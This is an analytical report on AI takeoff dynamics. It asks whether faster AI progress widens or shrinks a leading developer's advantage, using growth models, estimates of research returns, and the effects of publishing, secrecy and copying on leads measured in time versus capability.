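# Does a faster AI takeoff widen or narrow the leader's lead?

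## Takeoff, leads and the ways to measure them

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about whether a fast takeoff would help or hurt whoever is ahead when it starts. A simple example shows why. One AI developer has a six-month lead over another, meaning the follower needs six months to build what the leader has now. Then AI progress becomes ten times faster.

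The effect on the lead depends on who gets the speed-up, and when. Suppose both developers become ten times faster on the same day, because the speed-up comes from a tool that anyone can rent. The follower then covers six months' worth of progress in about 18 days, so the lead nearly vanishes in calendar time. Suppose instead that the speed-up comes from the leader's own newest system, and the follower gets it only by building an equivalent six months later. The follower is then still six months behind on the calendar, but the leader has used those six months to make what would have been five years of progress at the old pace.

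### What counts as a fast takeoff

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) separates how fast AI capabilities improve from how fast AI changes the world. These speeds can differ because regulation or scarce equipment could delay the effects of very capable systems for decades. For capabilities, Davidson mostly uses the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. For effects on the world, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. By either measure, a faster takeoff means the same change happens in less calendar time.

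The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI research is work that AI can do. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe a loop in which AI designs better software, which makes AI more capable, and the more capable AI designs the next round. Once a program can do an AI researcher's whole job, a company can run many copies of it. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that these copies would soon outnumber today's leading human researchers by orders of magnitude. Software improvements also don't require new factories, so manufacturing speed doesn't limit them.

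How much faster AI progress would become is guesswork, though people have tried to estimate it systematically. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 60% chance that such a loop would squeeze three or more years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance for ten or more years. The key inputs to its model are the modellers' own judgements.

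Progress may also speed up during the takeoff. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed. The first half of the model's capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A rival following the same path exactly six months behind would still be below the halfway mark when the leader finished.

### Three measures of one lead

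There are at least three ways to state how far ahead a leader is. The time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the level the leader has now. The capability ratio is the leader's level divided by the follower's level at the same moment, and the absolute gap is the leader's level minus the follower's. They need not move together. Take an invented scale on which twice the number means twice the research that a developer's AI can do:

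| | Start | Two years on | Four years on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's level | 20 | 60 | 300 |
| Follower's level | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Absolute gap | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Capability ratio | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Time lead | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |

The time lead here depends on how fast the follower is moving. The follower gains 10 points in the first year, and by the end it is gaining 400 points a year. Over the first two years, the gap doubles, the ratio falls and the time lead stays the same. Over the next two, the ratio doubles while the time lead halves. In either period, an observer could accurately report that the follower was catching up or falling behind, depending on the measure.

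Published figures mix these units. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of overall capability. Converting points into months requires a rate of progress. By Epoch AI's measure, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering. A gain of 8 points would take about seven months at the faster rate and sixteen at the slower one. The measured lag was four months, which suggests that the closed models gained those 8 points faster than their own trend.

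An index like this cannot show how many times more capable one model is than another, because its zero is set by convention. A score of 150 does not mean a quarter more capability than a score of 120. Percentage gaps in test scores are also hard to interpret. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Both can be true, because a difference of a few per cent on a test may represent a lot of work, especially where the top scores are close to the maximum.

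Even "months behind" is ambiguous. Gan distinguishes the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. In Gan's example, the lag is six months and the catch-up time is twelve, because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it and must close the rest of the gap through its own slow research. The six and twelve months come from a published scenario, and 81% is the value the model needs to fit them, so none of these figures measures a real rivalry. The example still shows that catching up can take longer than the calendar lag.

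### Exponential, superexponential and saturating growth

A savings account with a fixed interest rate grows exponentially. If one account holds eight times as much as another at the same rate, it will always hold eight times as much. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes the same point about the American economy, which would stay eight times the size of the British one if both grew at the same rate.

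If the bank now pays a higher rate on larger balances, each account grows by a rising percentage, which is called superexponential growth. The larger account pulls away because it always earns the higher rate. World output has behaved a little like this over the long run. Its doubling time fell from 539 years around 1500 to 33 years by 1913 and 19 years in 2019, according to figures from the economic modeller David Roodman cited in Davidson's takeoff report. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme case, a curve that would reach infinity on a particular date, so in practice growth has to depart from the curve before then.

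Saturating growth slows as it nears a ceiling, as a child's height does. A girl may be much taller than a brother two years younger, but by their twenties he may have caught up. The height gap closes even though she stays two years ahead of him throughout.

The shape of the AI capability curve is unsettled. Epoch's index has climbed in a straight line since late 2024, but a one-point gain does not correspond to a fixed gain in useful research, so that research could have followed almost any curve.

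### Decisive strategic advantage

Much of the interest in leads comes from the concept of a decisive strategic advantage in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has this advantage when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor with this ability might never use it, out of scruple or caution, or might try and fail.

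People disagree even about past cases. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, one participant proposed the United States of 1945, which had the only atomic bombs, as an example. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a lot of territory and most of its manufacturing, and was unlikely to collapse after losing a few more cities. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world that way, no small group inside it could easily have done so.

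Takeoff speed matters because a lead has to last long enough to make a difference. Davidson argues in his report that a faster takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread around the world, which would mean fewer serious actors and a better chance that one of them gains a decisive advantage. In the same 2014 discussion, Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could have this result, particularly if they surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. The scale of the task is a reason for some caution, since, as Christiano pointed out, a project with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries.

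If a faster takeoff widens leads, a single government or company might be able to dictate terms to everyone else. If it narrows them, several powers emerge with comparable systems and have to bargain or fight. There is also disagreement about which kind of lead would be decisive. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that being first would be enough. They describe AI development as a series of capability levels, no single one of which confers dominance, so an actor might need to reach level 30 while its rivals are still at level 15.

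### Do leads compound or erode?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the view of people who expect one actor to dominate. They argue that once AI does most of the work of AI research, the pace of progress depends on the quality of the AI doing it. Whoever has the better system then also improves faster, so any lead can only grow. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought a lead of only months could mean the difference between roughly human-level systems and substantially superhuman ones.

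Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that more chips let a laboratory run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that this cycle speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. The company thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they act in time. Anthropic competes in the race it describes, and the paper calls for tighter export controls.

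This view has had one early test. An Anthropic pitch deck, which Amadori and colleagues also quote, predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later rounds. In 2026 the best downloadable models were about four months behind, which doesn't look like a runaway lead yet. This counts only mildly against the prediction, because the later rounds have barely begun.

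The opposite intuition rests on followers' ability to copy the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make it harder to push the frontier forward than to reach it. A follower can also train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation), or a state can steal the model outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the leading companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop a determined, well-resourced government. Sometimes followers benefit just from knowing that something works. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, it published a graph of performance against computing power, and Forethought judges that the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce.

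Neither side denies the mechanism the other relies on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that AI could create a substantial lead if it keeps finding more efficient algorithms. Anthropic says China is close behind partly because of distillation and loopholes in the export controls, which in effect concedes that copying has worked so far. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) complains that the debate often relies on competing intuitions, without a shared framework for telling a temporary lead from a self-reinforcing one.

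Some of the confusion comes from merging two questions. The first is how much capability a fixed time lead, say six months, represents as growth speeds up. The second is whether the lead will still be six months once rivals have copied, borrowed from or outspent the leader. "Leads compound" is often an answer to the first question and "leads erode" to the second, in which case both claims can be right about the same race.

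*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, conflated a lead measured in time with a lead measured in progress, as Kokotajlo later acknowledged. It argued that if the future resembles the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, a three-year lead would be worth as much as a lead of 30 to 300 years was then. That conversion works if the lead stays at three years, but Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) argues that leads tend to shrink, because if everyone innovates ten times faster, a developer needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead. The review compares the simple case, in which nobody shares anything, to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows while the time gap stays at three seconds.

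In the example of two developers at the start of this report, the capability gap stayed the same and the lead in months shrank when both got the speed-up on the same day. When each had to develop the speed-up itself, the lead in months stayed the same and the capability gap widened.

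## How a fixed lead in time changes as growth speeds up or slows

If a follower reaches every capability level exactly D years after the leader, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows while the leader's percentage growth rate is rising and shrinks while it is falling.

Write Y(t) for the leader's capability at time t. The follower is where the leader was D years ago, at Y(t − D), so the capability ratio is R(t) = Y(t) / Y(t − D). Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

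ln R(t) = ln Y(t) − ln Y(t − D)

The right-hand side is all the proportional growth the leader has made in the last D years. As time passes, new growth enters that window and the oldest growth drops out. If g(t) is the leader's growth rate at time t (the slope of ln Y), then

d/dt ln R(t) = g(t) − g(t − D)

The ratio widens when the leader is growing faster than it was D years ago, stays the same when the two rates are equal, and narrows when the leader's growth has slowed. Since g(t − D) is also the follower's growth rate today, the ratio widens when the leader is growing faster than the follower and narrows when it is growing more slowly. In *Catch-up growth after AI*, Latham-Proença (2026) derives the same rule for the incomes of countries that adopt AI late.

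A high growth rate makes the ratio large, but the ratio only keeps widening if the rate keeps rising.

### A six-month lead on four kinds of path

With D set at six months, the ratios come out as follows.

| Leader's path | Moment or pace | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Doubles every year | 1.4 |
| Exponential | Doubles every three months | 4 |
| Exponential | Doubles every month | 64 |
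| Hyperbolic | Two years before the singular date | 1.25 |
| Hyperbolic | Six months before | 2 |
| Hyperbolic | One month before | 7 |
| Linear, from zero | After one year | 2 |
| Linear, from zero | After ten years | 1.05 |
| Saturating, from zero | After one year | 1.5 |
| Saturating, from zero | After three years | 1.02 |

If capability grows exponentially, a six-month lead always contains the same number of doublings. When capability doubles every month, the lead is six doublings, so the leader is 64 times as capable as the follower, and that ratio holds as long as the doubling time stays the same.

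In the simplest hyperbolic case, capability is inversely proportional to the time left before the curve would reach infinity. When the leader has one month left, a follower six months behind has seven, so the leader is seven times as capable.

A linear path adds the same amount every month, so the absolute gap stays constant but becomes a shrinking share of what each developer has. The saturating path in the table covers half the remaining distance to its ceiling every six months, so both developers approach the ceiling and the ratio between their levels tends to 1.

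The hyperbolic path starts with a smaller ratio than even the slowest exponential in the table, because two years before its singular date it is growing at only 50% a year, whereas yearly doubling needs a continuous rate of about 69%. So the size of a ratio is not enough to determine whether it is still widening.

### One law for all three outcomes

A single equation covers most of these cases:

dY/dt = kY^(1+φ)

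Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, g = kY^φ. The exponent φ (phi) measures how the growth rate changes as Y rises. If φ is 0.5, a developer that becomes four times as capable grows at twice the percentage rate.

When φ is positive, the leader's higher level gives it a higher growth rate than the follower, so the ratio of their levels widens. The leader's level would become infinite at a finite date, and when time τ remains before that date, the ratio is (1 + D/τ)^(1/φ). Setting φ to 1 gives the hyperbolic rows of the table. When φ is zero, both grow at the rate k and the ratio stays at e^(kD). When φ is negative, the leader's higher level gives it a lower growth rate than the follower, and the ratio falls towards 1.

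The absolute gap widens whenever 1 + φ is positive, so for any φ between −1 and 0, the leader gets further ahead in absolute terms while the ratio of its capability to the follower's shrinks. At φ = −0.5, for example, capability grows with the square of time. If the follower is six months behind, the leader is 4 times as capable after one year and 1.23 times as capable after five, but the absolute gap grows more than sixfold between those two points.

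The same law also shows that a head start in size can be a head start in time. To illustrate how larger economies might pull away, Forethought uses hyperbolic paths of the form Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting size. The singular date is 1/(kY₀), so it comes sooner for a larger start. Suppose the leader starts at size 2 with its singular date two years away, and the follower starts at size 1 with its date four years away. The follower reaches size 2, where the leader began, after two years, and it follows the leader's path two years late throughout. Meanwhile, the ratio of the leader's size to the follower's rises from 2 at the start to 3 after one year and 5 after eighteen months.

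The same is true of growth curves other than the hyperbola. If every developer's growth depends only on its own current level, by the same rule, then a smaller developer is at an earlier point on the same path. Saying that the bigger developer grows faster is then equivalent to saying that a fixed time lead is worth more and more.

### What "faster" can mean

People who say that AI progress will get faster may have quite different curves in mind, and a six-month lead fares differently on each.

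**A higher steady rate.** Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and each developer's capability doubles every year until it reaches some threshold, then every month after that. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 1.4 until the leader crosses the threshold. It then climbs for six months, reaches 64 when the follower crosses too, and stays there. In Latham-Proença's version, a permanent rise of B in the growth rate multiplies the ratio by e^(BD), where D is the lead in time, and the ratio then stays constant.

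Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of AI research running ten times faster with no change in the shape of its path. A six-month lead then covers ten times as much of the path, so the ratio of the leader's capabilities to the follower's stays the same only if the lead also shrinks tenfold.

**A rising rate.** The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's widens for as long as the growth rate rises, whether or not the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In an example from the same Forethought paper, capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and so on. This growth is superexponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. With a six-month lag, the leader would be 5.8 times as capable as the follower after six months and about 54 times after twelve.

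If AI progress hits a ceiling, reaching it faster makes the leader's advantage larger at its peak but ends it sooner. Suppose AI can improve by ten doublings, about a thousandfold, before it hits the ceiling, and the follower takes the same path six months behind the leader. If the path takes 24 months at a steady pace, the leader is at most two and a half doublings ahead, or 5.7 times the follower's level, and the follower catches up 30 months after the leader started. If the path takes only three months, the leader finishes before the follower starts. The leader then stays at 1,024 times the follower's level for three months, and the follower closes the whole gap in the next three.

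A quicker passage thus gives the leader a much larger advantage for a much shorter time. The leader's total advantage over the whole episode, measured in doublings multiplied by months, is 60 in both cases (ten doublings times six months).

Forethought expects that a real intelligence explosion could combine several of these shapes. On its suggested path, growth is exponential at human research speed, accelerates as AI shortens each round of improvement, settles into a faster exponential at machine speed, and finally flattens out. The ratio between the leader and a rival six months behind would be constant at first, then grow, then hold steady at a higher level, and finally fall almost to one.

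A plateau can also arrive early because AI speeds up only part of the work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a training process with two necessary steps whose compute requirements add together, where AI improves only one step. If both steps initially need the same amount of compute, reducing the improved step's requirement to zero only doubles overall efficiency. A leader that did this first would be at most twice as efficient as its follower, and only until the follower did the same. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and think spurts are very likely because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others.

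### The returns on AI software research

When AI does the research on AI software, each improvement speeds up the next, but the easy ideas also run out. The balance between these two effects determines φ.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) combine the returns on adding research labour (λ) and how quickly ideas get harder to find (β) in one equation. Once AI does all the research, software quality A follows dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), which is the general law above with φ = λ − β. Researchers more often quote the ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research effort, which is above 1 exactly when φ is positive.

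Their numbers come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so φ is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took four and a half months, progress would be ten times faster than at the start after about 17 months.

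These estimates are weak. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval extends below 1, so even the sign of φ is uncertain. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. Economists normally assume that extra researchers get in each other's way and that λ is at most 1. Keeping r the same but setting λ to 1 would reduce φ to about 0.28. Chan and colleagues add that the data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains credited to research may be due to more chips. However, most estimates omit improvements made after a model's main training run, so the true returns could be higher.

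The most damaging objection is that testing new ideas takes chips, and adding automated researchers doesn't add chips. Ho and Whitfill's own article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), includes a correction for this that cuts the returns to about a third, below the threshold of 1. Applying the correction to the averages above changes φ from 0.39 to roughly −0.54.

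Chan and colleagues' calculation includes only one developer. Adding a follower six months behind on the same path shows how much the correction matters. In every row below, the leader's first doubling takes four and a half months.

| Value of φ | Ratio after 6 months | After 12 months | After 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (no shortage of chips for experiments) | 2.6 | 4.9 | 35 |
| 0 (steady exponential) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
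| −0.54 (with the correction for experiments) | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

By month 17, the leader is either 35 times ahead or 1.6 times ahead. In the first row, the curve goes to infinity just two months later, so real growth would soon have to depart from it. At six months, though, the rows are too close to tell apart with today's measures of capability. Forethought goes further, arguing that returns measured over any finite stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns may change beyond it.

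A shortage of chips might also cap the acceleration without reversing it. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a formula in which chips and researchers can only partly replace each other. Under one version, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. The ratio between the leader's software and its followers' would eventually stop growing, but a six-month lead would then equal 15 years of progress at the old rate. Software might run out of room for improvement before the leader got that far.

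All of this concerns fully automated research, which hasn't arrived. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's figure that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback under partial automation would sustain an acceleration on its own if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point, based on Anthropic engineers' report that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain below 9%, but they also think the effect of each point is growing.

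The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. Drawing on the same model, he estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Cunningham and Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, work at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. In notes published by METR (2026), they describe the paper's calibration as very loose. They write that the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They do not think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

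As of late 2026, software feedback alone probably isn't strong enough to make the ratio between leader and follower grow while the time lead stays fixed. That may change as automation proceeds, and the returns after full automation could fall on either side of the threshold for a growing ratio. Weak feedback doesn't mean that progress is slowing today, because these tests hold chips and human staff constant while companies are adding plenty of both. The ratio depends on the actual growth rate, including growth from added chips and staff.

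### Where the fixed-lag rule breaks down

The rule treats capability as a single number, and the answer can depend on which number we use. In chess, a player rated 400 points above another has odds of about ten to one, whether the ratings are 1,600 and 1,200 or 3,600 and 3,200. If both players improve by the same number of points a year, the ratio of their ratings falls towards 1, but the odds stay the same. Similarly, a system that succeeds 99.99% of the time has a success rate only about 1% higher than one that succeeds 99% of the time, but it fails a hundredth as often.

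The choice of measure matters a great deal for AI. Epoch AI's index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a six-month lead equals seven points. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, so by their definition a seven-point lead makes the leader about 1,100 times as capable as the follower. If each point adds 9% to research productivity, the same lead makes the leader's research 1.8 times as productive as the follower's. Both ratios would stay constant if these trends continued, but the first suggests a much larger advantage than the second.

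The follower must also be on the same path, which requires more than equal talent. In Forethought's version of the research equation, AI labour is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. With λ at 1.40, a follower with half the leader's chips would progress at 38% of the leader's pace from any given level of software. It would take more than two and a half times as long to make the same gains, so the leader's lead in time would grow. Some followers never complete the path, and delay alone can't explain that. Commenting on a draft of Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), Rasmus Andersen objected that many poor countries still haven't fully adopted electricity, generations after the leaders did.

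Finally, the rule assumes that the two developers don't affect each other. Real developers compete for chips, staff and customers, and the follower can copy the leader's work or rent its tools. Copying shortens the lag, D. The ratio between their capabilities depends roughly on the growth rate multiplied by the lag, so a shorter lag can cancel out faster growth. If capability goes from doubling every three months to doubling every month, while the lag falls from six months to two, the leader is four times as capable as the follower both before and after.

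## Why time leads shrink when progress is shared

Real followers read the same papers as the leader and buy many of the same tools, so they don't have to make every discovery for themselves, as they would if they repeated the leader's path a fixed number of months later. In his original case for a dominant AI project, Kokotajlo allowed for this sharing but got its effect on the lead wrong.

Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could pull far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, because it can use everything others publish plus whatever it has kept to itself. The best-placed project is therefore the one with the most unpublished discoveries, even if the others discover far more in total. Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies "going quiet" early in the takeoff. They would stop publishing and rely on funding from investors or governments for perhaps five years,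 while still using public research. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would end up able to take over the world, even if the takeoff was gradual.

Kokotajlo confused progress with time when he inferred a lasting lead from a growing hoard. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* lists the forces that had seemed to matter. Spies and lost sales would shorten the lead, while a front-runner could lengthen it by attracting talent and investment, collecting more data and lobbying for rules that held rivals back. Overall, these forces seemed more likely to lengthen the lead, but the list left out the automatic shrinkage that comes with faster progress. The review concludes that, for a project that produces only a small part of overall progress, keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty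 years in the twentieth century.

### The toy model

In Kokotajlo's model, progress consists of discovering ideas. Each project discovers them at a rate proportional to the number it can already use. A project can publish a new idea for everyone to use, or hoard it, leaving rivals to discover it themselves.

Suppose every project keeps all its ideas secret. The leader has 200 ideas, the follower has 100, and both totals double every year. A year later they have 400 and 200. The leader's advantage has grown from 100 ideas to 200, but the follower is still exactly one year behind.

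Suppose the leader is 30 ideas ahead and both projects gain ten ideas a year, so its lead is three years. Then research speeds up everywhere. The leader now gains 100 ideas a year, 90 from the public pool and ten from its own laboratories. The follower gets the same 90 and finds eight of its own. After three years, the lead has grown from 30 ideas to 36, but it has shrunk in time to less than five months, because the follower now gains 98 ideas a year. In the comparison with two cars on a motorway ramp, Kokotajlo represents shared progress as a strong wind that supplies 90% of the leading car's acceleration and pushes the other car just as hard.

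The model also shows how quickly the time lead shrinks. Public ideas add the same number to both totals, so only private discoveries change the gap. Let g be the growth rate of the leader's total and s the share of its new ideas that it finds itself. If the follower is equally good at turning the ideas it has into new ones, the gap grows at the rate s × g. The leader's total grows at the rate g, so the gap becomes a shrinking fraction of that total unless s is 100%. When the gap is small, the time lead is roughly that fraction divided by g.

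The table shows what happens to a small lead while the leader's total doubles ten times at a steady rate.

| Share of new ideas the leader finds itself | Idea lead at the end | Time lead at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 times its initial size | 1/512 of its initial length |
| 30% | 8 times | 1/128 |
| 50% | 32 times | 1/32 |
| 100% | 1,024 times | unchanged |

In the first row, a six-week lead would shrink to about two hours. That is unrealistically short, because the model assumes everyone can use a published idea immediately. But the time lead shrinks in every row except the last, even though growth never speeds up. If growth did speed up, the lead would shrink further.

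### When a speed-up multiplies both sides

A published idea adds the same amount to both developers. A research tool that anyone can rent may instead multiply both developers' growth rates by the same factor. Suppose the leader is R times as capable as the follower, and both grow exponentially at the rate g. The ratio R then stays constant. The time lead, T, is how long the follower takes to grow by a factor of R:

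e^(gT) = R, so T = ln R / g

If the leader is twice as capable as the follower and capability doubles every year, the lead is one year. If both then grow ten times faster, the leader is still twice as capable, but its lead is about five weeks. The leader would have to be 1,024 times as capable as the follower to be a year ahead at the new pace.

This is shared acceleration. A rival gets private acceleration only by building an equivalent system itself. Real speed-ups can be a mix of the two, as when a company sells access to one model and keeps a better one for its own researchers.

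Gan's model of an AI treaty shows how a faster pace affects a frozen gap. Two countries stop their capability research but keep installing chips. At the start of the pause, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. After a year of the pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Research capacity quadruples over those two years, but the catch-up time only about halves, partly because knowledge from the leader closes a fixed 10.6% of the remaining gap each month in the model, however many chips the follower has.

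### How much of AI progress is shared?

Kokotajlo's 90% is an illustration, and the best available measurements don't divide progress into public and private ideas. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) come fairly close in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated how much of each model's score came from computing power, field-wide progress, the developer's lasting advantages and features of the individual model.

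Over the period, shared progress cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, or about three doublings of efficiency. The computing power used to train the top model rose nearly 5,000-fold, or about twelve doublings. Excluding company and model effects, shared progress therefore supplied only about a fifth of the gain at the frontier.

That is far below 90%, but the other four fifths isn't necessarily private, because rivals were buying more chips too. If everyone's computing power grows at the same rate, the capability ratio stays constant, as in the formula above, so a leader gains ground only by adding chips at a faster rate than its rivals.

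Mertens and colleagues also found evidence of trade secrets. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its computing power as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. But the researchers assumed each company's advantage was constant over the period, so their method can't show whether any advantage was growing. Efficiency also varied about 40-fold between models from the same developer. The data stop before AI was doing a large share of AI research, so they are weak evidence about a takeoff.

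Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models full sharing, in which every company publishes its findings immediately, so all of them work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. In this model, full sharing also lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 69, because the companies no longer have a race to win and each bears the full risk of catastrophe that its own research adds. Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep some of their research private.

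The effect of faster research on the leader's time lead depends on whether the leader publishes late or publishes only some of its ideas. If it published everything after six months, a follower that relied on those papers would stay six months behind however fast research went, and faster growth would widen the capability gap. If it instead kept a fixed number of ideas secret and published the rest, its time lead would shrink as research sped up.

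Even a little sharing can matter in the long run. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, assuming that efficiency improvements reach everyone. It accepts that proprietary advances could slow the catch-up substantially, but argues that it would still happen eventually unless shared progress stopped altogether. Similarly, in the toy model, the time lead shrinks whenever the leader gets any of its new ideas from others. But if the leader finds 99% of its new ideas itself, the time lead shrinks by less than 1% with each doubling, and the takeoff could easily be over before the loss mattered.

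### What could preserve the time lead

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that research could become 10 to 100 times faster without leaks and spying speeding up nearly as much, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and still needed four more years to make its own. A reader of the review made a related point that if research speeds up and secrets stay as easy to keep, a project can accumulate more of them before they leak. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but wasn't sure it would be enough to offset the automatic shrinkage of its time lead.

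That doubt seems right. Slow leaks protect the leader's private ideas, but they don't affect ideas that were public from the start. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from the public pool, perfect secrecy about the other 10% still leads to the result in the first row of the table. Secrecy keeps the time lead fixed only when almost all progress is private.

The same disagreement came up in 2025 in comments on Forethought's article about whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Kokotajlo argued that leaks would fall sharply once AI did the research, because no humans would hold the important secrets and a company could stop its AI systems from leaking. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but suspected that they account for only a small part of technology's spread. Davidson thought selling products and publishing results probably matter more, and a company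 has commercial reasons at least to keep selling.

A leader might also do a large share of the research itself. The review suggests that a single corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the toy model, the effect on the time lead depends on how inventive the follower is. If it is as inventive as the leader, the lead still shrinks, as the second row of the table shows. If it discovers nothing and relies entirely on the public pool, it gains 70 ideas for every 100 the leader gains, and the leader's capability settles at about 1.43 times the follower's.

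With yearly doubling, that ratio gives the leader a steady time lead of about six months. If both grow ten times faster and the leader still does 30% of the research relevant to its own progress, the lead falls to 19 days. To stay six months ahead at the faster pace, the leader would need to be about 35 times as capable as the follower, which means doing 97% of that research.

If later ideas are harder to find, the time lead doesn't change when all progress is private, because the follower meets the same difficulties in the same order. When progress is shared and the capability ratio is constant, harder ideas lengthen the lead. If they slow doubling from once a year to once every two years, a twofold advantage goes from a one-year lead to a two-year lead. But harder ideas lengthen the lead by slowing progress, so they can't stop it from shrinking in a faster takeoff.

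The reader also thought each kind of capability might have its own supply of easy ideas. Progress would then come in bursts, and different projects might lead in different areas. Kokotajlo thought these bursts might average out if taking over the world required many capabilities at once, but wasn't confident.

The runaway lead that Amadori and colleagues describe corresponds to the last row of the table, where no progress comes from the public pool. In that case the capability gap grows without limit, but the time lead stays fixed. The time lead grows only if the follower also has a handicap, such as fewer chips.

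An end to public research could have the same effect. Suppose the leader reached its current position while getting 90% of its new ideas from public research, and then everyone stops publishing. The follower must make the same progress at about a tenth of the speed, so a one-month lead grows to roughly ten months. The leader slows down just as much, unless its own AI can replace the ideas it used to get from others.

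## Imitation and catch-up when the frontier moves faster

In Kokotajlo's toy model, followers could use published ideas immediately but could never copy secret ones. In practice, a follower can usually reproduce what the leader has done, but it needs time, money and skilled people. Economists have modelled this since the 1960s, mostly for countries, and have reached conflicting conclusions about whether a faster frontier shortens or lengthens the follower's delay.

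### Why copying can be cheaper than discovery

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron (1962) agreed only broadly with Marx that less developed countries follow the path of industrial ones, as Germany followed England in the nineteenth century. A latecomer can use inventions that others have already paid to develop, and the further behind it is, the more of these there are. It can also adopt the newest version without a fight with the owners of older machinery. Gerschenkron called these the advantages of backwardness.

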